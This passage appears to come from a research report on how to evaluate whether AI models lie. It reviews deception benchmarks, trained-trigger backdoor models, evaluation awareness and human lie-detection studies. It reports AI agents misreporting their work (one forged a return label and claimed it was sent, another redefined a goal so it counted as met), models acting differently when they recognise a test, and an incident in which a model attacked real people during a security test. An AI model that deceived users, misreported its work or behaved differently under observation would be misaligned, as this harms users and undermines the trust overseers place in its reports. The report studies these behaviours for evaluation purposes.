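| With reliable records | 0.90 and 0.05 | 90.5% | 1.2 points | 36% |

The last column improves much less than the others. Even a perfect judge could not get above 39.5%, because the model never lies in the other 60.5% of such tests. Only using more situations, or situations where the model is more likely to lie, would raise that limit.

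The panel would be more accurate if the judges' errors were more independent. If the correlation fell from 0.1 to 0.01, 100 judges would count as about 50 instead of nine, and the evaluator would be right about 72% of the time instead of 60%. Kohli's results suggest that recruiting judges from different backgrounds may not be enough, since combining models from different developers helped so little. It might work better to have one judge read the conversation, another check the model's factual claims, and a third look at its log, so that a persuasive reply would not mislead all three.

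Known base rates would let an evaluator conclude more from a clean run. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who have seen no failures should use everything they know about the likely failure rate, because deliberately cautious limits can cause problems in later calculations. The hospital would make this mistake if it treated the 6% limit as a forecast and planned for 60,000 lies. Suppose verified records of comparable models supported an expected lie rate of 1%, with about as much weight as 100 checked conversations. Fifty clean conversations would then lower the expected rate to about 0.7% and give a 95% upper limit of 2% instead of 6%.

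Most of the improvement would come from the records, so it would depend on how comparable the old models are to the new one. A developer that changes how it trains a model may also change how often the model lies. If the records consist of earlier judges' impressions that were never checked against ground truth, they have the same errors as the verdicts they are meant to support.

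## Creating occasions to lie and establishing what the model believes

Evaluators can calculate a judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate only if they know which replies were deceptive. In studies of human lying, researchers usually know because they told the participants when to lie. With a language model, they have to create a situation in which it might lie and then find out whether it believed what it wrote.

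Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to answer billing questions. A patient has paid twice for a scan, and the hospital's written policy is to refund duplicate payments to the patient's card. The chatbot tells her that she can only get a credit towards future treatment. Anyone with the policy can see that this is false, but the chatbot may have misread the policy.

### Telling a model to lie

The simplest method is to assign the model a deceptive role, as RogueAI does with its guilty agent. An evaluator could instruct a chatbot to deny refunds and invent a reason, run the same conversation with an instruction to be honest, and show judges both conversations.

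In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built a collection of such answers from trivia questions. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer. They then asked each question twice more, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that encouraged lying, for example by giving the model a role to play or pressuring it to deceive. This gave them about 5,000 answers.

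An instruction to lie doesn't always produce a lie. In *Confidently Deceptive*, researchers told three models to give false answers to questions about ethical dilemmas, and a software grader classed between 64% and 100% of the responses as deceptive, depending on the model and the wording. A model could refuse, or openly label its answer as wrong. An evaluator who counted every response as a lie would record a miss whenever a judge correctly called a refusal or a labelled answer honest. Cooney and colleagues also caution that role-play may lead a model to believe the false claim, in which case repeating it isn't a lie.

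Researchers can instead train a model to say something false, but that makes its belief harder to establish. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the words automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. For most families, they found limited evidence that the models believed anything other than what they said. *Confidently Deceptive* includes tests of models trained to answer wrongly whenever an irrelevant trigger appears, such as a female name. Two of these models rated their own false answers, on average, as 84% and 87% likely to be correct.

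Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own and looked for signs that each one used its hidden belief. They trained one to believe that the user was female. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine forms and attributed the choice to the user's gender in its written reasoning. When the user asked directly, it denied having any information about their gender. The translation is better evidence of belief than a direct answer would be, because the model used the information to complete another task.

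The researchers point out that this method is partly circular. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the collection can contain only lies that somebody has found a way to detect. A software grader that read the models' reasoning did best, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on truths) was 0.82.

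Three other detectors, which used the models' internal activity or output probabilities, had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. People may not show the same drop, but an evaluator who tests judges on instructed lies shouldn't assume that they would catch lies that arise in other ways at the same rate.

### Comparing a pressured answer with a neutral one

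An evaluator can also give a model a reason to lie without telling it to, then compare its answer with the one it gives when it has no such reason. Ren and colleagues do this in MASK with 1,500 examples. Each pairs a proposition that the model can affirm or deny, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", with a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie about it.

The researchers put the model under pressure and record its answer about a proposition. They also ask about that proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to check whether the model's answers are consistent. A second model then identifies the position each answer commits to, and a program compares the positions. If the neutral answers are consistent and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the researchers count it as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict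 with one another, they record "no belief" and don't count a lie, whatever the answer under pressure was.

The evaluator would ask the hospital chatbot several times, with no patient present, how the hospital returns a duplicate payment. She might also ask what a billing clerk should do with one. If the chatbot always answers "refund the card" but tells the patient that only a credit is possible, she has good evidence of a lie.

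Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as the share of examples without a lie, so evasive and "no belief" cases can raise it. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 86.9%, although it was explicitly honest on only 13.9% of the examples. It lied on 13.1% and was evasive or had no stable belief on the other 73%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more capable model from early 2025, scored 73.4%, although it was explicitly honest on 47.6%. An evaluator who needs answers known to be honest for her judges should use only the explicitly honest ones.

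Running each prompt only once also misses some lies. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples, compared with 26.6% when they ran each prompt once.

The method assumes that the model believes its neutral answer. To check this, Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its pressured answers had been true. Its admissions and denials matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This gives the assumption some support, but a model that lies in neutral conditions could also lie in the follow-up. A pressure prompt can also change what a model believes, for instance by mentioning new evidence, so the researchers excluded prompts of that kind.

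Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, reject the assumption that a neutral answer is honest. They use puzzles with provable answers. Each puzzle lists which people can contact each other and asks whether a message could pass along a chain from one person to another. In the same conversation, the model gets an easier question about part of the chain. If it answers only the easier question correctly, Wu and colleagues treat that answer as its belief and the other as a possible deception.

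They acknowledge that a model might be guessing on the hard question, so they also measure whether its errors lean consistently in one direction. They take a high score on both measures as strong evidence of deception, and for most of the 16 models they tested, both rose as the puzzles got harder. But a model that tends to assume a chain is complete when it loses track would also make more errors on harder puzzles, and those errors would also lean in one direction. The puzzles are better evidence that neutral answers can contradict each other than that a model intends to mislead.

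### Checking that the model knows the fact

Customer service gives a model a realistic reason to lie, since a company can save money by denying people what it owes them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test with 112 such cases in areas like refunds, deposits and insurance claims. Before each conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. If it answers wrongly, the researchers don't score the case for deception.

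The model then talks to a customer, played by another model, for up to ten turns. In one version, it has a private business goal that favours denying the claim, but no instruction to lie. In another, it is instructed to deny the claim and give a false explanation. A third version has no conflict of interest and shows how often the model makes false statements anyway. A software grader must quote any false statement, which counts only if the quotation matches the transcript exactly.

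In 48 of the 112 cases, the customer isn't entitled to the remedy and the model is right to refuse. These cases would also be useful for testing human judges, because a judge who treats every refusal as a lie would be wrong only about the honest ones.

The knowledge check covers only one fact. If the hospital chatbot admits that the patient can have a refund but invents a £10 fee, the check doesn't show that it knew there was no fee. The researchers assess such claims separately by comparing them with the false claims the model makes when it has no conflict of interest.

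A model might also answer the check correctly and then lose track of the policy eight turns into a conversation. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it is made, whereas for some earlier researchers a contrary belief in any context was enough. Under the stricter definition, passing the check makes it likely, but not certain, that a later false statement about the policy is a lie.

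### Running the same task with and without pressure

A model under pressure may give a false answer for reasons unrelated to the pressure. To find out, researchers run a matched clean task, which has the same goal and facts but no incentive to mislead. The hospital's evaluator could run the patient's request with and without an instruction to keep refund costs down, and compare both answers with what the chatbot says about the policy when asked neutrally.

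| Neutral question | Patient asks, no pressure | Patient asks, pressure to cut costs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card refund | Card refund | Credit only | A lie that the pressure brought out |
| Card refund | Credit only | Credit only | A lie without the pressure, or a failure to apply the policy in conversation |
| Credit only | Credit only | Credit only | An honest mistake |
| Answers vary | Either | Credit only | No stable belief, so no reliable label |

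She would need to repeat each run, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt by chance.

Running matched tasks with and without pressure can reveal deception that the neutral versions alone would miss. *SWE-DeceptionBench* gave seven models software tasks with impossible or conflicting requirements. GPT-5.5 recognised the problem but presented the goal as achievable in 2.5% of neutral tasks (3 of 120) and 55% of pressured ones (66 of 120). In one task, a user asked for proof that a system had no defects, although the team had only three days and a few test accounts. Without pressure, GPT-5.5 explained that testing could not prove this. Under pressure, it redefined "zero-defect launch" as a release with no open blocking defects within the planned tests, and concluded that the system qualified. Pressure did not affect every model this way, as Claude Opus 4.8's rate went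 from 3.3% to 1.7%.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out work with software tools, in simulated versions of everyday applications. It pairs each of 477 tasks that put the agent under pressure with a matching task without the pressure. The pressure may be a threat to the agent's future use, a sponsor's preference, a limit on searches or a damaged file.

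In one task, a user asked for a cabinet to be returned and the return label forwarded to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

A software auditor decides whether an agent's report is deceptive by comparing it with the record of the same run. If the result of an action arrives after the agent has written its report, the auditor cannot use it as evidence of what the agent knew. In the hospital example, a log showing that the chatbot opened the refund policy would count against it only if the chatbot did so before replying.

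Such a record is strong evidence of what happened, but it shows only what information reached the agent, not how the agent interpreted it. Zhang and colleagues therefore define deception by whether the report misleads the user, not by what the agent intended. Some agents finish a task without meeting the planned pressure, so comparing all runs with planned pressure to all clean runs can understate the pressure's effect. A damaged file makes a task harder as well as more tempting to misreport, so an increase in false reports might come partly from the agent's confusion.

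### Human labels as a reference standard

Several of these tests rely on software judges, which researchers usually validate by comparing their labels with people's. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, two researchers independently labelled 100 responses. They agreed on 92% in one category and 90% in the other, and a third researcher settled the disagreements. Three models then labelled the same responses. Kimi K2.6 became the judge for the whole test because it matched the final human labels on 94 responses, while the other two matched on 88 and 89.

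The 94% is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same sample to choose the judge and to measure it. The judge, Kimi K2.6, was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own responses.

Even with a larger sample, human labels would miss lies that fool the labellers. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are deceptive, and the labellers recognise 30 of them and correctly label the 60 honest ones. A software judge that copied the labellers exactly would agree with them on all 100 replies but miss a quarter of the deceptive ones. A judge that made no mistakes would agree with them on only 90, so the researchers would choose the worse judge. If an evaluator used these labels to measure how well people detect deception, she would be checking people's impressions against those of other people, and would count any lie that fools nearly everyone as honest.

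The software grader in *Confidently Deceptive* also matched people well. It flagged 89% of the responses that most human labellers called deceptive, and they agreed with 94% of its flags. But when the researchers gave three other models the same instructions and 600 responses, the grader's labels matched theirs only 70% to 82% of the time. In the worst case, two graders gave opposite labels to 183 responses, so one of them must have been wrong each time. The researchers had no ground truth to show which one, so they warn that agreement is not the same as accuracy.

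Human labels are more useful when people label something they can check. Ren and colleagues had people repeat the steps that software performs in MASK, and the resulting labels agreed on 86.4% of 150 examples. Those people only had to identify which position an answer took, which a careful reader can do. Comparing that position with the neutral answers then showed whether the answer was a lie. The labellers in *SWE-DeceptionBench* could also read the models' written reasoning.

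### Measuring how far the listener was misled

A model can deceive without saying anything false, which MASK doesn't cover. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, approach this from the listener's side. Their measure, belief misalignment, is how much further from the truth a conversation leaves the listener, per message from the speaker:

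belief misalignment = (error after − error before) / number of speaker's messages

Suppose the patient at first thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital will refund her card. It will, so her error is 0.5. After two messages from the chatbot, she puts the chance at 10%, and her error is 0.9. The belief misalignment is (0.9 − 0.5)/2, or 0.2. When a conversation covers several facts, her error is the sum of her errors on each fact.

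Abdulhai and colleagues had models talk to each other in roles such as a seller and a house buyer, and used another model to estimate the listener's beliefs. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Belief misalignment, the gap between the listener's beliefs and the truth, had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.738 for how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction, 0.672 for a count of deceptive statements and 0.609 for a count of false ones. With 60 dialogues, the 95% interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so misalignment's lead over the belief-change measure may be due to chance.

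The measure doesn't show what the speaker believed. The chatbot would score 0.2 whether it had lied or misread the policy, and it would score zero if it had lied but the patient didn't believe it. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the house seller, whose instructions listed the true features of the house, but an evaluator would need a knowledge check to rule it out elsewhere. The correlation also compares the measure with people's impressions of deception, which have the same weakness as other human labels.

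### When the model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does in use. Evaluation awareness can break that assumption, although a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

Anthropic used readings of its models' internal activity to look for cases where awareness of being evaluated affected a choice. It found a link in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

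It is hard to predict how a model will behave if it thinks it is being tested. It might behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it thinks no real people will be harmed. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

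A model's reasoning during a task may conflict with its answer to a direct question, which makes it hard to establish what the model believes. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Neither the incident nor the audit scores measure lying, so they can't show which explanation accounts for honesty. Researchers could separate the two by giving a model the same occasions to lie while varying how much each one looks like a test.

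A model's awareness of being tested affects estimates of how often it lies more than it affects tests of judges. If a model lies in 2% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, an evaluator would measure a lie rate of only 0.2%. She could still use the few lies she collected to test her judges, though they might differ from the lies the model tells in ordinary use. In matched tasks, a dramatic threat or bribe can also make the pressured version look more like a test than the version without pressure. Ren and colleagues tried to make their prompts realistic by having people write them and by avoiding stock names such as "John Doe".

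## When repeated contact improves judgement

Suppose the woman with the tick box talks to the hospital's chatbot every day for a week before she gives her verdict. Her judgement might improve because she has more time and more statements to go on, or because she has several separate conversations instead of one. It might also improve if somebody tells her after each conversation whether the chatbot's answers were right, or if she keeps the transcripts and searches them for contradictions. Researchers have tested all four, and only the feedback and the transcript searches clearly help.

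### More statements from the same speaker

In most studies of lie detection, judges see very little of each speaker, so they can't learn how a particular person behaves when lying. Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019), in *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, let judges see more of each speaker. In two experiments, 241 students watched four speakers each make 32 short statements about simple actions, such as bouncing a ball. The speakers described or denied the actions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Nobody told the students which statements were lies.

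Cash and colleagues calculated sensitivity (d′) separately for 16 combinations of speaker and statement type. It ranged from −0.31 to 0.21, where a negative value means that the students suspected truths more than lies. Judges of strangers average about 0.20, so seeing 32 statements from one person gave the students no visible advantage. The researchers averaged over all 32 statements, which could hide a small improvement towards the end.

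The speakers had rehearsed half of their statements three times, and the students heard only the third telling. Rehearsed descriptions were harder to classify than unrehearsed ones. The students also tended to believe rehearsed statements more, whether they were true or false.

More questions may not help either, since RogueAI players who used all eight did no better than those who stopped early. Even friendship has mixed effects, because a friend knows many facts that a lie has to fit, but the liar also knows what the friend believes and can watch for signs of doubt. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, a research review, describes experiments in which people lying to friends got better over time at managing their story, fluency and manner, while people lying to strangers became less animated. It suggests that familiarity probably helps the liar more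 than the listener, because listeners seldom expect a lie. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations could adapt to her in the same way.

In the card game from *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, players had useful evidence but did not fully use it. A player and another participant saw the same seven red and blue cards, and a computer picked one at random for each of them. Reporting a blue card could win money, so anyone whose card was red had a reason to lie. If only one of the seven cards was blue, a report of "blue" was suspicious.

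In the first experiment, 102 players judged 90 such reports each. They caught 44.2% of the lies and wrongly suspected 20.2% of the truths, with an average d′ of 0.94. A formula fitted to the known lies reached a d′ of 1.44 by relying on the odds. The players used the odds too, but they were also more suspicious in rounds where they had lied themselves, even though their own lies did not predict the other person's. They had no way to discover this over the 90 rounds, because nobody told them who had lied and the other participant could change from round to round.

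### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to find out whether people learn when to rely on a language model, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 hard two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size would be smoother, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

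The researchers told the adviser, an AI model, which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent facts. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In all three groups, it agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so the more helpful advisers did not agree more often. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

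| Experiment | Participant's first answer to the final question | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Switched, adviser always correct before | Switched, half correct | Switched, never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students, including those given only hints) | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
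| 3 (same students) | Sure and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults advised by a model) | Usually sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

When nobody told them the correct answers, the students in the second experiment followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times as readily as one that had been right every time. Feedback made a difference, but 61% of the students in the first experiment still followed the adviser that had never been right. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched by chance.

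The first two experiments took place at different times, so the students may have differed in other ways. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. They also made the final question much harder for the adviser, which had to talk students out of a correct answer that they held with 95% confidence on average. Chance could easily explain the gap between 38% and 48% without feedback, but the gap between 67% and 21% with feedback is far too large for that.

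The 67% is a poor result for those students, because the adviser's final answer was always wrong. Feedback had shown them that the adviser was right four times, and they then gave up a correct answer more often than students who had the same adviser but no feedback (38%). Feedback protects people from a source that keeps giving bad advice, but it can leave them more exposed to one that gives good advice at first and bad advice later.

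People learned how far to trust the source, but they don't seem to have become better at telling a true answer from a false one. In the first experiment, half of the final answers that the adviser argued for were true, and the students adopted 76% of the true ones and 82% of the false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all four experiments, people who felt 90% sure of their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true correction than a false one. For those who felt only 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, where this protection is weakest.

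Instead of having conversations, some students in the third experiment saw a one-line hint claiming that a particular answer was correct. With feedback, 25% followed a hint after four correct ones and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The track record therefore mattered for hints as well, and on their main measure the researchers found no reliable difference between its effects on hints and conversations. Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%). A judge might learn as much about a model's reliability from a list of its past answers, marked right or wrong, as from talking to it, and would be less exposed to its arguments.

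### Trust that starts high

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers. In the first conversation, 83% of the people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. After four conversations with feedback, the model's success rate was 90% if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed. The record made little difference for human advisers (51% and 45%).

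Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in models starts high and falls when they see evidence of errors. But a good record may also increase trust. The advisers' first answers were true more often than their final ones, which made the first answers somewhat easier to argue for. When the researchers compared conversations in which true and false answers were equally likely, the model's success rate rose from 74% at the start to 90% after a perfect record.

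People noticed some errors even without feedback. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the adviser adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always correct and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Afterwards they also said that the adviser that was always wrong had made more errors. Yet they followed both advisers equally often on the final question.

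These results come from short conversations in a single session, and the participants earned nothing for being right. Feedback in everyday life is also seldom as quick or certain. A patient who takes a chatbot's advice about a bill may learn months later that the advice was wrong, or never find out.

### Feedback on errors and feedback on lies

Jones and colleagues measured whether people relied on the model's advice, not whether they accused it of lying. Afterwards, they asked participants whether any wrong statements had been honest errors or the result of an instruction to mislead. In the first experiment, students who had received only wrong advice rated honest error 5.7 out of 7 and an instruction to mislead 5.9. The model could have answered correctly but was following instructions to mislead, so the students had learned that its advice was wrong but not why.

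The hospital's judge would have the same difficulty if she heard only that the patient was entitled to a refund on her card. To learn about honesty from that feedback, she would also need to know what the chatbot says about the refund policy when someone asks neutrally.

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), each receiver played 20 rounds with the same sender, who either always told the truth or had interests opposed to the receiver's. After every round, the receiver learned whether the sender had lied. The fifth round counted for more than the others.

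About a quarter of the time, hostile senders told the truth until the fifth round and then lied. This earned them more than any other strategy observed, because most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious than usual in that round. Even perfect feedback could not reveal a lie the sender had not yet told. A week of accurate answers about visiting hours is therefore weak evidence of how the chatbot will handle a disputed bill, and the evaluator needs to check some answers where the hospital has money at stake.

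### A week of messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied longer contact in their research on romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers befriend someone by text for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. They asked volunteers to message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told to deny being an AI. The agent delayed its replies, made small typing errors and had a life story, in one version as a freelance software engineer in Mumbai.

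On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% (about ten) did so for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human. They also rated the AI higher on trust questionnaires and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

In the terms of truth-default theory, some events triggered suspicion, but simple excuses restored belief. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, it was believed again after apologising for being forgetful. A longer relationship gives a deceiver more chances to make mistakes, but it also builds goodwill that makes excuses easier to believe.

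After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome reinterpret earlier oddities as obvious signs. That could explain why the signs seemed obvious afterwards, but not why so many people chose correctly, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The participants had apparently seen enough during the week to tell the partners apart, but had not used it until asked. Their choice was also easier than a judge's usual task, because they knew that exactly one of the two partners was an AI.

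The compliance figures are less reliable. The sample was small and came mostly from a university community, and the contact was compulsory. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some of the difference may have come from the apps. The AI may also have gained trust by being more attentive than a person doing this as part of a job. The lie was about whether the partner was a human or an AI, so the study can't show how well people would have spotted false statements on other subjects.

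### Searching the record

With a record, a judge can compare answers without having to remember them. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) had 24 people do four innocent tasks, while 24 others committed a mock crime and then claimed to have done the tasks. Interviewers questioned everyone about the tasks and pressed for quick answers. Some questions covered central facts, such as what the first task had been, and others covered minor details, such as the number of chairs in a room. A week later, without warning, the participants had to answer the same questions again. Interviewers who judged straight after a single interview were right 54% of the time and caught 40% of the liars.

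In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) gave 475 students and 142 police officers transcripts of both interviews, side by side. None of these readers had met the suspects. Those who weren't told what to look for were right about 75% of the time. Others were told to count contradictions, evasive answers such as "I don't remember", or both. Their accuracy ranged from 60% to over 90%, and was highest when they used both cues.

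The surprise mattered because in earlier studies, liars who knew that more interviews were coming repeated a prepared story, while honest people's memories shifted a little each time, so the two groups were about equally consistent. The kind of difference between accounts matters too. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment in which people recalled an event twice. Details they added the second time were 87% accurate and details they left out were 93% accurate, but details that contradicted their first account were only 49% accurate. A judge who treats every difference as a sign of lying will accuse many honest people.

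These accuracy rates may not apply to chatbots, which don't forget over a week as people do. A chatbot with access to the earlier conversation can repeat its story word for word. Without that access, its answers may vary by chance even when it is sincere. Planned cross-examination is meant to address both problems.

### Fourteen linked tasks

Models' work records can also reveal conduct that a short test misses. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a chain of 14 consulting tasks for a startup, each building on the ones before. The models also faced pressure from events such as research data disappearing or investors demanding a report within two weeks. A second model acted as supervisor, and a third read the full history and marked deceptive replies. No people took part in these exchanges. The models date from November 2024 to August 2025, so their deception rates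 are weak evidence about current models.

The auditor marked 21% of Claude Sonnet 4's replies as deceptive, the lowest rate of any model, and 79% of replies from an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, the highest. Some models had done much better on short tests. GPT-4o's deception rate was 29.3% on one short test and 63.7% here. o4-mini's failure rate was 5.0% on another, which did not measure deception, and 31.3% here. The tests also had different tasks and scoring, so the length of the interaction may not explain the increases.

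Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the auditor judge the same histories twice, once seeing the whole history and once seeing only the step after each event. It found 7.1% more cases of deception with the whole history. Some of the extra cases were omissions or misleading statements that came several turns later. Most of the deception was therefore visible in a single step, and a long chain of tasks may be useful mainly because it gives a model more occasions to deceive.

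In one history, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify its sources in a particular way. The model kept failing to do so, then claimed to have learned the requirement while still citing sources incorrectly. A reader who saw only that claim would have had no reason to doubt it.

Unlike the students without feedback, the supervisor lost trust in the more deceptive models. It had the company's documents, the full text of recent exchanges, summaries of older ones, and instructions to keep assessing the other model's reliability. But the supervisor and the auditor were both language models reading much the same text, so they could make the same mistakes.

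### Spending five sessions on one judge

An evaluator who can bring each judge back five times could use the early sessions for practice. She would use conversations where she knows whether the model lied, and tell the judge the answer after each one. She should then test the judge on new conversations, some honest and some deceptive, because a judge who has just seen several lies may have become more suspicious but no more accurate.

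Before giving a final verdict, the judge should see the transcripts of all the model's sessions side by side, including some in which the model could have gained by lying, and be asked to look for contradictions. No experiment has yet tested this whole procedure on a language model's lies. But five friendly chats without feedback or transcripts would probably raise the judge's trust in the model whether or not it was honest.

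## Questioning the model adversarially and checking its answers

People are poor at detecting lies when they can only watch and listen, but professional interrogators do far better when they can ask questions. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert was right in all 33 interviews, and five others were right in 97.8% of 89 interviews.

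### Getting a confession

In the experiments described in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014), students played a quiz for cash prizes with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the experimenter left the room, the students had a chance to look at the answer sheet, and in the first experiment 4 of the 33 did. An interrogator who trains police and soldiers then interviewed each student for about four minutes, with questions that included how the student had known the right answers, how somebody might cheat, and what the partner would say in the next interview. The interrogator threatened an investigation if the student had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad.

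All four cheaters confessed, and nobody confessed falsely. Someone who believed every student would have been right about 29 of the 33, so the second experiment is more informative. In it, five US federal agents conducted the 89 interviews, 40 of which followed a game with cheating. They obtained 34 confessions, none of them false. Someone who answered "cheated" after a confession and "honest" otherwise would have been right about 83 interviews (93.3%), only four fewer than the agents, who were right about 87.

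The 34 students who watched recordings of 36 of these interviews scored 93.6%, about the same as the confession rule. The agents' skill was therefore mostly in getting cheaters to confess, since almost anyone could then tell who had cheated. In the first experiment, 136 student observers scored 79.1%.

Vrij and colleagues objected in 2015 that the results did not demonstrate expertise because the task was so easy that anyone could have performed perfectly. Levine and Blair (2018) reject that premise in *Accurate expert deception detection*, arguing that high accuracy is possible when the content of people's answers is revealing and the interrogator can seek an honest confession. Having untrained people conduct the same interviews would show how much of the result depends on training.

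The choice of questions can also make judges less accurate. *Diagnostic Utility*, by Levine, Blair and Clare, reports six studies in which small differences in questioning predictably changed how well people told lies from truths. Some questions raised accuracy above 70% for both students and experienced judges, while others lowered it below chance. An evaluator who gives her judges a script should first test it on known lies and truths.

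### Holding back the evidence

An interviewer who already has evidence doesn't need a confession. She can instead use a technique called the strategic use of evidence, which *Improving professional observers veracity judgments* (2020) describes. She first asks the suspect for a free account and doesn't interrupt it. She then asks about the matters her evidence covers, without yet revealing that she has any. Innocent people tend to mention the incriminating facts, while liars tend to avoid or deny them.

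The interviewer reveals the evidence last, and *Verbal Lie Detection* recommends doing this in steps, from vague to precise. She might first say she has information that the suspect recently visited the central station, and only later that camera footage shows him collecting a package there at 7.30 p.m. on 24 August. Liars who begin to suspect that she has evidence often change their story to fit it, according to *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*. For example, a suspect might admit to being in a shopping mall but still deny entering the shop where a robbery took place. He would then have contradicted both the evidence and his own earlier account.

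Police trainees who learned the method judged mock suspects correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for trainees who had not. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) considers it by far the most promising method people can use, but cautions that it works only if the interviewer has reliable evidence beforehand, and that innocent people contradict evidence too. A contradiction therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't prove guilt.

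Brennen and Magnussen are more critical of methods that look for signs of lying in the statement alone. The most widely used method is a checklist of features that supposedly mark real memories, such as unexpected complications. An assessor who set the threshold to catch 95% of lies would also flag 75% of true statements. Setting it to flag only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. Both thresholds give a d′ of about 1, similar to that of the formula that picked out the deceptive agent in RogueAI by its style.

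Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. People in such experiments judge many statements one after another, so they learn what counts as long or detailed in that set. An investigator often has only one statement and nothing to compare it with. Brennen and Magnussen suggest scoring only each person's first decision, which would also suit tests of people who will judge a model from one conversation.

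### Making lying harder work

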